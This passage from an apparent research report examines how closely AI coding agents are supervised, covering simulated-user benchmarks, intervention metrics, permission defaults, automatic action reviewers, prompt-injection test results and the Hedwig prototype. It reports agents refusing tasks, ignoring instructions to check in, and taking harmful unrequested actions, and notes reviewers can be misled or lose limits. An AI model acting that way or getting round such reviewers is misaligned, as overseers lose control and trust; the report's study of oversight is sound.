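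*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 75 tasks from existing single-prompt benchmarks. Only the simulated user's manner comes from real sessions. Its messages are short and direct, following SWE-chat's "expert nitpicker". The simulated user has the full specification but opens with a vague request and reveals the requirements one at a time. It can also search and read the agent's files, so its feedback can refer to the code.

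*SWE-WhatIf* also uses recorded sessions, but it replaces the list of messages with a model of what the user wanted. The model contains each outcome the user wanted, the criteria for accepting it, and the conditions under which the user raised or dropped it. For Ines's session, one criterion might be that the stored codes must not change. The simulator could then object if an agent renamed them, even though Ines never wrote a message about renaming.

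Recorded sessions make realistic tasks, but few can be replayed. *SWE-Together* turned only about 1% of its source sessions into tasks, partly because it excluded work that depended on live services, private credentials or deployment. Such benchmarks therefore leave out many of the situations when a supervisor is most useful, such as when an agent is about to alter a live database.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

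Wu, Zhao and colleagues asked four people to read pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulator, and say which was real. They chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements. The confidence interval (40.5% to 51.6%) includes 50%, so they may have been guessing.

A user simulator can sound human and still respond differently from the person it imitates. *SWE-WhatIf* tests this with two agents that replay the same session. One is told to repeat the actions the real user objected to, and the other is told to avoid them. If the simulator reacts as the user would, the second agent should usually score better. With *SWE-WhatIf*'s simulator, the second agent won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied the rest. With the simulators based on *SWE-Together* and *SWE-INTERACT*, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

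In 96% of replays, the *SWE-Together* simulator let the agent carry on at some point where the real user had stepped in, according to a language model that labelled the replays. When an agent took a new path, the simulator often had no recorded message that fitted. In 52% of replays, *SWE-WhatIf*'s own simulator intervened too much, asking for extra work that the real user never wanted. The comparison may favour *SWE-WhatIf* because the researchers were testing their own design and had to adapt the *SWE-INTERACT* simulator to sessions it wasn't made for.

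They also asked 16 users of coding agents to each provide one of their sessions and read how a simulated version of themselves handled it. The participants marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Thirteen of the 16 agreed that the simulator asked for things and reacted as they would.

In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra and colleagues compared a simulated conversation with a real one from SWE-chat and found a similar pattern of a brief opening followed by precise corrections. But in some runs, the simulator never mentioned a requirement that the final tests checked, so the agent lost marks for the simulator's omission. These omissions accounted for about 12% of the causes they assigned to failed runs.

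Simulated users can also be too helpful. For *UserSWE*, a Tencent benchmark, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 13,530 sessions with a commercial coding assistant in which the code changed. Only 19% opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause. Their simulated user therefore varies from turn to turn and is sometimes vague or confidently wrong. When they replaced it with one that was always clear and right, three of the four agents they tested did better and finished sooner.

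None of these simulators gets tired or distracted. The one in *SWE-WhatIf* reads every tool call and its result, which few developers do. *SWE-WhatIf* also assumes that the real user was satisfied with everything they didn't object to, so if a developer missed a flaw in the original session, the simulator won't look for it.

### Scoring the help as well as the code

*SWE-INTERACT* scores only the final code, using the tests and grading rules of the original benchmarks. It can show that an agent does worse when requirements arrive gradually, but it gives no credit for needing less help.

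*SWE-Together* reports how much the user helped the agent separately from whether the run passed. A language model checks the final code against a list of weighted goals, and the run passes if the score is at least 0.85. The measure of help, "User Correction", is the number of explicit corrections plus 0.2 for each nudge, such as a sceptical question. New requirements and ordinary questions don't count, which avoids blaming the agent when the user wants something more.

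The other two benchmarks combine success and help into one number. *SWE-WhatIf* multiplies the share of goals met, s, by a factor that compares the number of follow-up messages in the replay with the number in the real session:

score = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

If the real user sent three follow-ups, an agent that meets every goal after three follow-ups scores 1 × 4/4, or 100%. An agent that meets half of the goals after one follow-up scores 0.5 × 4/2, which is also 100%. A developer who needs the whole feature would much prefer the first agent. The formula also counts a two-word approval as much as a long explanation.

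*UserSWE* avoids this problem by giving no credit for partial solutions. An agent that passes all the tests after k turns, out of a maximum of K, scores (K + 1 − k)/K, and one that never passes scores zero. With a limit of five turns, success on the first turn scores 1 and success on the fifth scores 0.2. Any particular weighting of turns against success is hard to justify, though, because a turn can take the user ten seconds or half an hour. Reporting turns and success separately lets readers apply their own weighting.

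### Rankings with and without a user

Agents that do best with complete instructions don't always do best in conversation. *UserSWE* tested 11 agents on 72 conversational tasks, then tested the four highest-scoring agents on 42 single-prompt tasks as well.

| Agent | Single-prompt tasks solved | Conversational tasks solved in one turn | Solved within eight turns | Mean turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
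| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.6% | 31.9% | 76.4% | 3.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.3% | 25.0% | 80.6% | 2.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 12.5% | 81.9% | 3.44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.5% | 18.1% | 80.6% | 3.40 |

Fable 5.1 was well ahead on single-prompt tasks but came last of the four agents after eight turns. First and last were only four tasks apart out of 72 by then, and Fable lost some tasks because it refused to do them. The table is therefore better evidence that conversation narrows the differences between these agents than that it reverses their order. GPT-6 Astra solved only nine tasks on the first turn but 59 by the eighth, so a one-turn test would greatly underrate it for a developer who is willing to reply.

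*SWE-INTERACT* shows that tasks become harder when the requirements arrive in pieces. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks from a complete prompt and 26.7% in conversation, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%, which moved it from last of five models to third. The confidence intervals for the conversational results overlap, so its third place is uncertain.

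Raghavendra and colleagues attribute about a third of the causes of failure to technical bugs and another third to the agent forgetting requirements it was given earlier. An agent has less opportunity to forget in a single-prompt test, because all the requirements are in one message.

The choice of simulated user can also affect the ranking. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the user, GPT-5.5 solved slightly more tasks than Opus 4.8 (25.3% against 22.7%). With GPT-5.5 as the user, Opus 4.8 led by 30.7% to 24.0%. Each figure comes from one run through 75 tasks, so chance could explain the reversal, but a ranking based on only one simulated user is also uncertain.

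In *SWE-Together*, agents that solved more tasks also needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92 across the seven models. Opus 4.8 passed 63% of runs with an average User Correction of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7, the weakest model, passed 40% with 2.17. The researchers take this as evidence that stronger models need less intervention. The correlation partly follows from how corrections are measured, because code with more defects gives the simulator more to correct. The 0.8-point difference is also modest, since even the best agent needed more than one correction per task.

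*SWE-WhatIf* compared its ranking of five newer models with Agent Arena, a ranking based on sessions with real users. The two rankings differed on the order of only one of the ten pairs of models. *SWE-Together*'s ranking differed from Agent Arena's on two pairs, so the evidence that *SWE-WhatIf* is closer to real users is a difference of one pair. DeepSWE, which has no user, put Claude Opus 5.5 in joint third place, while all three rankings with a user put it first.

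The best agent also depended on how detailed the user's opening request was. GPT-6 Sol came first and Opus 5.5 third on detailed requests, while Opus came first on brief ones. These groups contain 26 and 32 tasks, too few for a firm ranking. Still, a team that writes long specifications might reasonably choose a different agent from a team that works things out in conversation.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own work

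Simulated users can be kept constant, but they only approximate a developer with a deadline and a real project. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much human help their agents need at work. Each company collected and analysed its own data, and no outside group has published a check of the figures below.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An automated classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.

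Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, so even if every task had succeeded, the agents would have succeeded without one in fewer than half of all tasks of that length. If 70% of the tasks succeeded, that share would be below 35%.

Ramez Naam estimated from OpenAI's chart that the 80% horizon for unaided work is about 15 minutes. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is just over three hours. The models differ, and Naam had to read values off the chart, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two figures count. A task doesn't count as unaided if a researcher steps in for any reason, including a change of mind or a correction the agent would soon have made itself.

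Suppose agents succeed on 70 tasks out of 100, and people intervene in 40 of those 70. The unaided success rate is then 30%. If nobody had intervened, the agents might have succeeded on anywhere from 30 to 70 tasks, assuming that no intervention caused a failure. Naam's approach gives the bottom of that range, and the overall success rate gives the top. Estimating where the true figure lies requires an experiment in which researchers let agents work on a random share of tasks without intervention.

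The classifier's results also cover only tasks whose outcome it could determine. An experiment that ends with a passing test is easier to classify than a disappointing research idea, so the excluded tasks may have needed more human judgement.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. If the staff had done nothing but supervise, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. They also had to plan research and discuss results, so the actual time must have been lower. An intervention rate from such an organisation partly reflects how much time people have to notice problems.

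**Anthropic's index.** Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that happens at each level of automation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, devised the scale to rate a list of more than sixty research tasks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main definitions:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
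| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI does everything, with no person involved |

At the levels between AL0 and AL3, AI only assists. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so about two-thirds was at AL3. Anthropic found no area of the work at AL5. It based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

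The index measures how the work is divided, which neither success rates nor intervention counts capture. It doesn't show how much supervision AL4 work received, because reading every line and glancing at a summary both count as supervising. The jump from 1% to 26% may also overstate the change, since a small improvement can move many tasks from just below a threshold to just above it.

Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If a model overrates the independence of work that it or a similar model did, the index will be too high. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics. They could check a random sample of the ratings with the people who did the work.

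### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

A record of human help is useful only alongside a reliable judgement of the result. METR has looked at whether a project's maintainers would merge agent-written code that passes automatic tests. Maintainers need more than passing tests because they have to work with the code afterwards. For example, a change can pass every test and still duplicate an existing function. Such problems may help explain why agents score lower when METR judges their work as a whole.

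Tests can also reject good work. In one *UserSWE* task, a test required a function named "estimate_battery_level_percentage". An agent failed because it had named its function "voltage_to_percent", even though the function gave the same results. *UserSWE* allows its judges to request a modified test in such cases, as long as the original faulty code still fails it. The judges made at least one request in 14.6% of runs, and about half of the requests succeeded.

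Wu, Zhao and colleagues scored the human-written code changes from the original sessions in the same way as the agents' work, and 73 of the 93 changes they could extract (78%) passed. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as explaining the cause of a bug before fixing it, which a finished change can't show. Opus 4.8's 63% looks better when compared with this 78% than with a perfect score.

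A study of maintainers needs a similar baseline. If maintainers reject 40% of agents' changes, readers also need to know whether they would reject 10% or 35% of human changes to the same project. Ideally, maintainers would judge both without knowing who wrote which, and give a reason for each rejection. The reasons matter because a bad variable name takes a minute to fix, while a change that breaks another feature may take a day.

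The person who supervised the agent is a poor judge for this purpose. She may have approved code she didn't fully understand, and if her approval is the measure, her lack of scrutiny would count as success.

### One hundred runs

An invented example shows what can go wrong when only the developers check an agent's work. In January, a team gives an agent 100 tasks, and it makes mistakes on 40 of them. The developers notice and correct the problems in 30 of these tasks, but accept the other ten with the problems still there. In June, the team gives an agent another 100 tasks of the same kind and intervenes only 15 times.

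If developers intervene 15 times instead of 30, the agent may have improved. It may now go wrong on 20 tasks instead of 40, while the developers still notice three-quarters of the problems and miss five. But the developers may instead be checking less closely. If the agent still goes wrong on 40 tasks and they notice only 15 of the problems, they miss 25.

| | January | June: better agent | June: less attention |
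|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an intervention | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Runs without an intervention | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| Runs that were right without help | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Accepted results with a flaw | 10 | 5 | 25 |

The team's log contains only the first two rows, which are identical for both versions of June. Interventions have halved and the team has accepted every result. A manager who saw the log would probably conclude that the agent had become more autonomous, which is true in one version, but in the other the work has got worse.

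Someone has to examine the accepted results to tell whether the agent improved or the developers stopped looking. If an independent reviewer checks 20 of the 100 at random, she will find one flaw on average in the first case and five in the second. Because the sample is small, if she takes three or more flaws as a sign that the developers stopped looking, she will be wrong about 5% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second.

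The audit has to be independent of the original supervision, because a colleague who skims for the same reasons as the supervisor will miss the same flaws. The reviewer doesn't have to find every flaw, though. If she finds only half of the flaws in each version, she will still find five times as many in the second as in the first.

In practice, people also intervene because they have changed their minds or want to do a step themselves, so the numbers won't divide as neatly. The fall in interventions per session among Anthropic's staff is open to the same doubt. Benchmarks with simulated users avoid the problem because the simulator checks every agent equally closely, but this also means they can't show whether real supervisors have stopped checking.

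### Figures a team could report

A team that wants to describe its agents in use could publish five figures for each period:

- **Correct results:** the share of all runs that produced a correct result according to an independent audit. Abandoned runs count as failures.
- **Unaided correct results:** the share that were correct without an intervention, also according to the audit.
- **Interventions per run:** corrections of the agent's mistakes, counted separately from new requirements, missing information and answers to the agent's questions.
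- **Human time per run:** minutes spent on planning, watching, correcting and reviewing.
- **Missed flaws:** the share of accepted results in which the audit found a flaw, with the number of results checked.

Human time is the hardest to collect because much of it doesn't appear in the logs. A team could ask developers to time themselves on a small random sample of tasks. It would need to repeat this occasionally, since habits change.

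A team should break down all five figures by how long the tasks would take a person, because it can lower its intervention rate by handing over easier work. With enough tasks at each length, it could report a time horizon for the agent and supervisor together. For example, it might find that they complete tasks of up to four hours correctly 80% of the time, with one correction and 15 minutes of the supervisor's attention. If the agent alone reaches 80% only on tasks of up to 30 minutes, the team can judge whether the longer tasks are worth those 15 minutes.

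## Permissions and check-ins in deployed agents

The time a supervisor spends on an agent also depends on how often the product requires their input. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy doesn't have to rise with its capability, because the people who build it can choose how much autonomy to give it.

The default setting often determines how closely developers supervise an agent. In February 2026, a developer who kept Claude Code's default settings had to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced an opt-in preview of a mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead. Auto mode became the default on some plans in August, and by late November Anthropic listed it as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. A developer who has kept the defaults throughout now sees few routine prompts,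 so her agent has become more autonomous without her deciding to trust it more.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example, from OpenAI's own use of Codex, of how much automatic review can reduce stops for human approval. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 needed no approval because they stayed inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that the agent's commands can reach. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have stopped the agent until a person answered. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three cases reached a person. The ratio depends on the work and the sandbox, but OpenAI's general figure is also about 200 times fewer stops.

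### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's permission rules depend mostly on what an action would do, and Codex's on where it would take effect. The table compares the two products' defaults for sessions on a developer's own computer, except where it mentions the cloud.

| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a person about | The first file read outside the project, and anything the user's own rules reserve for her | Edits outside the project, and commands that need the network |
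| Runs without review | Most file reads, and most edits inside the project | Reads, edits and commands inside the sandbox |
| Lets the user pre-approve | Particular commands, though auto mode sets aside very broad rules | Particular commands |
| Isolation | Optional sandbox | Sandbox without network access; separate containers for cloud tasks |
| Automatic reviewer | On; checks most other actions | Off; if switched on, checks requests to leave the sandbox |

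Claude Code applies the user's rules first, then allows ordinary reads and edits, and sends most other actions to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and sending sensitive data elsewhere. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In scripted runs, where nobody may be available to answer, it starts in manual mode and refuses actions that lack approval.

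A developer can also write a rule that makes Claude Code ask her before every push to the shared repository, even in auto mode. Telling the agent not to push has a similar effect, because the classifier treats that instruction as a limit. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule when she needs a guarantee.

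OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes separate Codex settings for what the agent can reach and when it must ask. If a project has no version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode, presumably because mistakes there would be harder to undo. In the cloud, Codex has network access and passwords while it installs what the project needs. Before the agent starts, it removes the passwords and, by default, goes offline. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, still advised users in September to begin with the mode that asks a person. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retired a stricter setting, which asked before any command outside a trusted set. Teams that want a person to approve particular commands inside the sandbox now have to write rules for them.

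A sandbox enforces its limits whatever reasons the agent gives, but Codex can still damage files inside the project without asking for approval. A classifier can detect that a command would destroy work, but it can also misclassify a command. Claude Code users can combine the two by turning on the sandbox.

### What automatic reviewers catch

In OpenAI's tests, the Codex reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for instance by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of cases in which an agent was following malicious instructions hidden in material it had read. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers also misled the reviewer, and that it does not guarantee security. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't stop harm done inside the sandbox.

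In the experiment with planted dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier did far better than the paid testers. According to Anthropic, the testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human approval therefore added almost nothing to the classifier, at least when testers were clicking through prompts in somebody else's project.

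Percentages from different tests can't be used to judge which company's reviewer is better, but Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same 72 scenarios with hidden instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. Without these safeguards, the success rate was 0.09% for Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap came from the models. OpenAI's reviewer cut the rate by more than two-thirds, whereas Anthropic's had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, so the result may be out of date.

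### Where developers want the agent to stop

Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed want an agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% want it to pause when instructions are ambiguous.

The current defaults only partly meet these wishes. Claude Code's classifier blocks deployments to production, and Codex asks before it uses the network, but both generally let the agent edit a project's login code without asking for approval. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a skill calls for them. In February, Anthropic had described clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks as an important kind of oversight and said it trains Claude to ask them. Developers who want these questions may now have to request them.

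Developers tend to want check-ins where agents have given them trouble before. Among those who step in because the agent uses too much time or money, 63% want a check-in when it uses more than expected, compared with 20% of other developers. Among those who step in because it changes more than they asked, 59% want a check-in when it departs from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. Wu and colleagues found no such link for risky commands. Teams that set check-ins by asking developers what bothers them may therefore be less prepared for rare, serious failures than for frequent annoyances.

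Respondents answered an open-ended question about what would make developers give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 who gave usable answers, 66% wanted more reliable agents, for instance ones that check their own work. 35% wanted to see what the agent does and why (observable), 34% wanted limits on what it can do (bounded), and 19% wanted to be able to undo or contain its mistakes (reversible). Overall, 59% mentioned at least one of these last three. One respondent would allow broad freedom "if it were difficult for the agent to create a large, silent failure."

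The wording of the question affected how often developers mentioned limits. Among 90 developers who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Part of the drop comes from having to choose one thing. Developers may also care about limits mainly when they think about leaving the agent alone.

Only 20% of all respondents log or audit what agents do, while 63% require approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restrict access. Default settings could explain some of the difference. Codex can export a record of tool results and approval decisions, but only if someone turns this on. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses these logs. When a security tool flags unusual activity, an AI system examines the record and sends its analysis to the security team, who can then notice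 problems in runs that nobody watched.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that teams agree on permissions, because autonomy varied so much between developers. Otherwise, the protection around a shared database depends on which developer starts the agent.

### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to ask

The settings in Claude Code and Codex stay as they are until someone changes them. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a prototype coding agent that learns how often to check in from a developer's earlier responses. They first surveyed 21 engineers. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two preferred them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

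Hedwig records approvals, refusals, corrections, changes to plans, and how carefully the developer reviews the agent's work. It uses this history in two ways. It stores corrections as short notes and gives the model the relevant ones at the start of a later task. Separately, a small statistical model, which the agent's language model can't see or change, scores each proposed action. It is a logistic regression, which has the form

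p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w·x)))

Here x contains 13 features of the action, such as the size of the edit, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has refused similar actions. The weights w and the constant b start from the designers' assumptions, and Hedwig adjusts them after each decision. If the developer refuses a few changes to one file, Hedwig becomes more likely to ask about that file again, and approvals make it less likely to ask.

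Before it uses the score, Hedwig checks the action against fixed limits. A developer can write "never write to files under config/prod/", for example. Hedwig shows her how it has understood the rule, and the program around the model then enforces it. If no limit applies, the score decides. In the demonstration, the thresholds were:

| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Acts, and lists the action in the session summary |
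| 0.20 to 0.90 | Acts, and flags the action for inspection after the run |
| Below 0.20 | Asks first |

The middle range is very wide. If the score is the probability that the developer would approve, Hedwig goes ahead with an action that she would refuse three times out of four. Whether that makes sense depends on how easily she can undo it. Suppose a question costs her c minutes and an unwanted action costs D minutes to repair. Asking is worthwhile when

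(1 − p) × D > c

With a threshold of 0.20, the two sides are equal when D is 1.25 times c. If answering takes half a minute, the threshold is right for actions that take under 40 seconds to undo. For an action that takes ten minutes to repair, Hedwig should ask whenever the score is below 0.95. Fixed limits and Hedwig's requests to approve plans cover some of these cases, but the score doesn't yet reflect reversibility.

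Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. They gave it the history of an invented cautious developer, then that of a permissive one, each consisting of 20 decisions repeated three times. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same preferences. Claude Opus 4.7 judged that four of the changes called for a check-in with the cautious developer and none with the permissive one.

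| Agent and developer | Check-ins | Needed check-ins made | Unneeded check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Claude Code, cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Claude Code, permissive | 0 | None needed | 0 |

Claude Code missed two check-ins, both for changes that its instructions explicitly required it to ask about. Developers' most common complaint in real transcripts is also that agents ignore instructions. Both findings are a reason to have a program enforce important limits. However, the comparison left out Claude Code's own permission prompts, and Claude Code can enforce rules too.

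The test provides little evidence on whether Hedwig's learning works. Each condition ran once, with no real users. The cautious and permissive versions differed by only two check-ins, and that difference might not come from the learned weights, because a separate rule reduces check-ins for anyone who approves at least 90% of actions. In another demonstration, the weight on risky kinds of change moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and towards asking for the permissive one, the reverse of what one would expect. Other weights may have compensated, or the sign may be reversed in the paper.

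A more basic problem with learning from approvals is that developers may approve prompts without reading them. A typical Claude Code user approves nearly every prompt, so under Hedwig's 90% rule she would count as wanting fewer check-ins whether or not she read them. Hedwig's record of how carefully she reviews could help to identify whether she has stopped reading, but only a study with real developers would show whether it does.

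### Whether a person should approve every action

Anthropic advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. It argues that such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is being able to intervene when necessary. As evidence, it reported in February that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. It also estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API were irreversible. At that rate, someone who approves every call approves about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one.

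Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent permission prompts can make people less safe, because some users avoid them by giving the agent full access or writing very broad rules. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command that starts with "python".

Both companies sell coding agents, and an agent that stops less often is a more attractive product. Anthropic says that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and the chief executive of Microsoft also argue that models can do more than people ask of them, but their agreement adds little because they have the same interest. The evidence that people approve prompts inattentively is stronger, because researchers outside these companies have also found that they do.

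Much of the other evidence is observational. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June, and found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manual approval sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The difference may partly reflect the kind of work involved, because Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged 1% of manual approval sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, auto mode would have the higher overall rate, with 7.2 harmful sessions per 10,000 compared with 6.3 for manual approval.

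Monitoring can replace approval only if someone is watching, and the February figures are a poor guide to whether users watch today. Users who switched on auto-approval then chose to, and may have planned to watch the agent, but people who start in auto mode because it is the default haven't made that choice. Even an attentive person can't interrupt a deletion that takes a second. Wu and colleagues also cite an old observation that people get less practice at catching failures as an automated system fails less often.

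Anthropic seems right that requiring approval for every action is a poor main safeguard, but it hasn't shown that human monitoring works well enough in its place. A narrower rule would require approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic comes close to advising this, since it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Asking for permission less often might not be enough to make people pay attention, though. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many permission prompts. The prompt probably also has to show what the action would change. Wu and colleagues suggest adding such previews and propose testing whether they lead to better decisions.

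### Matching the design to the reason for stepping in

Permission systems mainly guard against dangerous actions, but developers more often step in because the agent misunderstood the task or chose a poor approach, and a sandbox won't catch either. Different reasons for stepping in call for different designs:

| Why the person steps in | What helps | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a mistake | Limits and automatic review for harmful actions; a way to undo the rest | Harmless-looking code that does the wrong thing |
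| The agent lacks context | Confirming the goal first; asking when unsure; remembering past corrections | Facts that neither side thinks to mention |
| The person is undecided | A plan or quick first version, and an easy way back | She still has to look at it and choose |
| The person wants to do the next step | A rule that stops the agent before that step, such as a commit | The agent has to wait for her |

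Some of these designs could have stopped the script that Ines stopped. If her shop's database was on another server, Codex would by default have asked before connecting to it. Claude Code's classifier might have recognised the script as a change to a production system and blocked it. Hedwig would have refused to run it if Ines had already written a rule against changing stored codes. But if the agent had been working on a test copy of the database inside the project folder, the script could have run without objection, and the agent would then have built the feature around capitalised codes. To avoid that, the agent would have had to ask, before writing the script, whether anything else used the codes.
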